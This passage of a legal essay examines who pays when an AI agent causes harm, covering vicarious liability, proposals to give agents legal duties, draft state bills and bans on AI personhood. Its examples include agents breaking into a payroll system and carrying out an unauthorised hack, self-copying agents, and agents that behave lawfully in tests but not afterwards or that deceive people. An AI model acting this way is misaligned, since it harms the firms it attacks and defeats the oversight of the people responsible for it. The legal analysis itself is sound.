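Every proposal so far puts the legal duty on a person or a company. Some lawyers would also put one on the AI agent, or have courts reason as if it had one. This might let the firm with the empty payroll account rely on vicarious liability, under which one party pays for another's tort even if it did nothing wrong itself.

### Why an employer pays for an employee's tort

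When a bakery's driver carelessly hits a parked car, the car's owner can sue the bakery. The bakery has to pay even if it chose a good driver and maintained the van. It profits from the deliveries and decides how its drivers work, so most people find this fair.

Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, an employer is not liable when an employee pursues an independent course of conduct without meaning to serve the employer. English courts apply a similar rule. In 2013 Andrew Skelton, an employee of the supermarket chain Morrisons, copied payroll data that the company had entrusted to him and put it online. More than 5,500 of his colleagues sought damages from Morrisons. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the company was not vicariously liable because Skelton had been "pursuing a personal vendetta", as New Law Journal (2020) reported.

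The bakery pays because its driver breached a duty to other people to drive carefully. An AI agent has no legal duties. O'Keefe (2025) writes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that telling AI agents to follow the law is currently like telling cows or rocks to follow it, because no law applies to them. An agent without duties can't commit a tort, so its user or developer has no tort to answer for. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* describes the same problem, since vicarious liability requires a human agent or employee who is primarily responsible, and there may not be one.

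### Asking what a human would have done wrong

O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, discusses two ways round this. One is the "fictive approach", in which a court asks whether a human who did what the agent did would have broken the law. If so, the court charges the agent's principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. Lawmakers don't have to change the legal status of AI for this, and lawyers are used to such exercises. For example, they can discuss whether the King of England acted lawfully even though nobody can prosecute him.

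Rhode Island's 2025 bill turned the comparison into a rule. A February 2026 bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, does the same but holds the developer directly liable, regardless of who the principal is. Developers would be liable, however careful they were, when an AI system causes injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" did it. If a person acting in the same way would have had the necessary state of mind, the court would presume that the system had it too. The developer could try to rebut that presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states. It could also avoid liability by proving that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The New York State Legislature's *A. 8833* would apply the same test to injuries to people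 other than the user.

In version B of the payroll break-in, the test is easy to apply. A debt collector who broke into a customer's payroll system and paid his client's invoice from it would have committed a tort and probably a crime, so the developer would pay. But the Rhode Island bill excuses the developer if the agent's conduct resulted from the user's negligence. If the supplier's employee had switched off the approval prompts, the firm might have to sue her or the supplier instead. A developer facing a large claim would have a strong incentive to look for such a lapse.

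The comparison gets harder as agents behave less like people. O'Keefe expects agents that copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once and erase their own memories, and he doubts that jurors could say what a human doing the same would be guilty of. The Hugging Face attack already comes close to this, because the agents left notes that disagreed about whether to go ahead. A jury could treat them as a single hacker with doubts, or as a gang in which some members were more to blame than others.

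Carelessness is hard to judge even for a single agent. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that an agent that pursues ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the sense that matters to tort law. But a model may produce a medical diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could call careless. A court could instead compare the model's error rate with that of human doctors, but once most doctors use the model, their error rate is largely the model's own, and the model can hardly fall below that standard.

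The comparison can also let a careless developer escape liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer had connected it to an unreliable database. A human who reasonably trusted the database would have done nothing wrong, so there would be no tort to attribute to the developer, even though the developer chose the database.

Vicarious liability could also fail in Version C if the testers had told the agent that everything around it was a simulation, as happened in some of Anthropic's tests. A human hacker who believed this might not have intended to rob anyone, so the developer would benefit from having misinformed its own agent. The firm could answer that a reasonable hacker would have noticed that the target was real. But the firm would probably do better to sue the developer for its own negligence, so vicarious liability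 is safer as an addition to negligence than as a replacement for it.

Ramakrishnan would build the comparison with humans into negligence law. Under current law, he argues, a developer whose agent defrauds a stranger is in much the same position as a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and repeats market tips. Someone who loses money on the tips can't sue the trader, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. He wants courts to recognise that developers have a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or crime if a human did it. He would also let such a case reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. These changes would remove two of the biggest obstacles for the firm in version B, though it could still lose if the jury believed the developer had been careful.

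### Duties without rights

O'Keefe prefers the other fix, the "actual approach", which gives agents legal duties of their own. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes calling AI agents "legal actors", which can act and owe duties but need not have any rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the case of small children, who have many rights and few duties. An agent could owe the firm a duty to stay out of its payroll system without being able to own property or sue anyone.

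Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality. Spanish tax law, for example, can treat an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted as a taxpayer. The precedent is only partial, because an inheritance has money in it to pay the tax.

The case for actual duties rests partly on what agents can do. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They also think it would be unjust if a company could replace an employee with an agent and leave nobody bound by the employee's duties. Paul Ohm makes a similar complaint about the Hugging Face attack.

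O'Keefe adds a reason that concerns future laws. Suppose a legislature forbade AI agents to copy themselves onto other people's computers. No human could break that rule, so asking what a human would have been guilty of in the agent's place gives no answer. If the agent itself had legal duties, a court could find that it had broken the rule and then apply vicarious liability as usual.

O'Keefe and colleagues are more interested in preventing harm than in assigning blame for it. They want developers to design "law-following AI", agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals order them to. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when getting caught would hurt its principal too much. They compare the henchman to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the legal consequences he might face. The law-following design would help against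 both misuse and misalignment. In version A, the agent would refuse the thief's order, and in version B it would report that the accounts department wasn't answering.

It is much less certain that developers can build such agents. At Hugging Face, some agents recognised they had no permission and the attack went ahead anyway, so the problem was not mainly ignorance of the law. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited illegal activity in 2025, though the company had removed some safeguards for the hacking tests. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to pass tests of lawfulness before taking on government jobs in which lawbreaking would be especially dangerous, but are undecided about how much to require of private companies. An agent could also behave lawfully in a test and unlawfully afterwards, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that lawbreaking may be hard to detect once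 agents can deceive people.

A common objection is that most crimes and many torts require a state of mind, which software may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts can't see into human minds either, so they infer intentions from outward evidence. An AI agent's instructions, training and written reasoning provide plenty of such evidence, though the written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. If inferring intent proved too difficult, a legislature could create separate AI-agent offences that require no state of mind. Judges might still resist treating AI agents as bound by law, since the Ninth Circuit recently described an AI assistant as a tool.

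O'Keefe and colleagues note that enslaved people also had duties without rights, and they reject slavery as a model for anything. The comparison is a weak objection if AI agents have no interests of their own. If some turn out to have them, it will be harder to justify imposing duties on them while denying them any protection. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that question open. They also suspect that people will be tempted to grant agents rights once the agents matter to the economy.

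### Who the principal is

An agent with duties but no property can't pay damages, so the firm still needs a principal to sue. In version B the obvious candidate is the supplier. The agent broke in while trying to collect the supplier's invoice, which seems to fall within the scope of its work, and the supplier would have to pay if a member of its staff had done the same. The employee who gave the instruction is not the agent's employer, just as a manager is not her team's employer.

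The supplier has a good argument that it is a client and not an employer under Yao's comparison with independent contractors, because its employee specified only the result. A court could then look to the developer, which trained the agent and may have run it on its own servers, but the developer would answer that it was only supplying a service. A legislature could settle the matter by naming the developer, as Rhode Island's bill does. That is probably the better choice, because the developer can change how the agent behaves.

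Vicarious liability is least helpful when an agent abandons its task. Ramakrishnan describes an agent that is supposed to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. It would be hard to call the fraud part of its job. If the agent in version B had emptied the payroll to rent servers for itself, its principal could make the same argument that Morrisons made about Skelton. Skelton's colleagues could at least sue Skelton, but the firm would have nobody to sue unless the court extended the scope of employment much further than it does for people.

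In version C the developer trained the agent, set the task and ran the test, so no one else is a plausible principal. The developer might still argue that the attack fell outside the scope of the agent's work. Attacking an outside firm defeats the purpose of the test, just as an employee sent to sit an exam would defeat its purpose by burgling the examiners. This argument should fail if the agent was trying to complete the task, because the developer had told it to hack and its only error was to hack the wrong company.

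The answer is less clear if other companies were involved. Ramakrishnan points out that a testing firm, a data supplier or a cloud company may be badly at fault even though nobody would consider it the agent's principal. Developers of open models may also escape liability, because a downloaded model no longer acts on its developer's behalf. He compares such a model to a young man who gets job training from a charity and later commits a tort while working for someone else.

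### What legal personhood would add

A company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its shareholders aren't liable for its debts. Full legal personhood would put an AI agent in a similar position, so the firm could sue it directly for the missing money.

The comparison with companies, which List also uses to argue that machines might be responsible, has limits in law. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish "fictional" persons, which the law creates, from human beings, whom the law recognises. A company is a fictional person that exists to organise rights and duties among people. They say the same of rivers with legal personhood, where the legal person is, strictly speaking, an organisation connected to a group of humans. An agent with no people behind it would be a more unusual legal person than a company or a river.

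Leibo and colleagues think this matters less, because they regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart. A legislature could let an agent hold money and make it answerable in court without letting it vote or deciding whether it is conscious. Their main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides abroad behind a series of companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. If an agent has outlived its owner, a court could similarly seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

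Alexander and colleagues instead see a lawsuit against a ship as a way to reach owners who are absent or unknown. An American case from 1828 was formally against 422 casks of wine, but nobody treated the wine as a person. If they are right, a legislature could let courts seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person. Either way, somebody has to find the money. A ship has to enter a port eventually, but an agent might keep its money in cryptocurrency that nobody else can transfer. Leibo and colleagues therefore want agents to have a stable legal address, for instance through registration with a trusted authority.

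### Whether a penalty would matter to an agent

Sparrow thought that a machine must be able to suffer to be punished, but deterrence may require less. An agent that needs money to keep running has a reason to avoid fines even if it feels nothing when it loses money. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further and argue that AI systems with goals different from ours should have rights to own property and make contracts. Such systems would then have something to lose, and could often gain more from trading with people than from fighting them.

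This argument suits an agent that plans years ahead and cares what happens to its property, but the agent in version B had no savings and was trying to get one invoice paid. A fine on one copy of a model may also make no difference to thousands of others. A court could still take away an agent's registration or shut it down, as it can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. That would stop the agent from doing more damage, but it would be closer to a product recall than to punishment.

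### Empty shells

According to Clifford Chance, supporters of personhood argue that an AI agent with its own legal status could hold insurance and give victims a clear defendant. This status might also encourage innovation by protecting developers from unlimited liability, as incorporation protects investors.

That protection is also the best argument against personhood. Suppose a developer registers each of its agents as a separate person and gives each $5,000. An agent takes $400,000 from a firm's payroll account and loses it. The firm sues the agent and wins but collects only $5,000, while the developer keeps the fees from all its other agents. Courts sometimes make owners pay the debts of a company they set up as a sham, but claimants can't count on it. A legislature could require every agent to carry enough insurance, but the developer could buy the same insurance in its own name.

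Personhood therefore adds little when the developer is known and solvent. The argument for it is stronger when an agent has money and nobody can find an owner, which is still rare. Even then, personhood could obscure human responsibility. If the agent were the official culprit, investigators would have less reason to ask who had released it without a way to switch it off. In version C, they might never discover the engineers' mistakes.

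### Laws against AI personhood

In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The idea drew heavy criticism, including an open letter from more than 150 experts. In 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

Some American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho was the first, in July 2022, with an act that also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes Tammy Nichols, a supporter of the act, who said "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee has also passed such a law. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives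 approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood. It briefly drew wide attention for its ban on marrying chatbots, but its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, is also concerned with liability. Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to outlaw the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it". The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026.

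The directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, writing in News From The States, object that the Ohio bill would settle by law whether machines can have feelings, which is a question of metaphysics. They have a point, and Ohio can hold developers liable without answering that question. The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids the question. It would stop AI models from making contracts or being parties to a lawsuit, and would prevent defendants from relying on a model's autonomy, unexpected behaviour or apparent intent.

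A ban on AI personhood keeps developers from shifting liability to an AI system with no assets, but it doesn't decide who pays. In Idaho, the firm in version B would still have to prove that somebody was careless. States with such bans can still use the fictive approach, because it treats the agent as a thing throughout. It is less clear that they can impose actual duties on the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues insist that duties don't require personhood, but a court might read a broad ban as excluding duties too.
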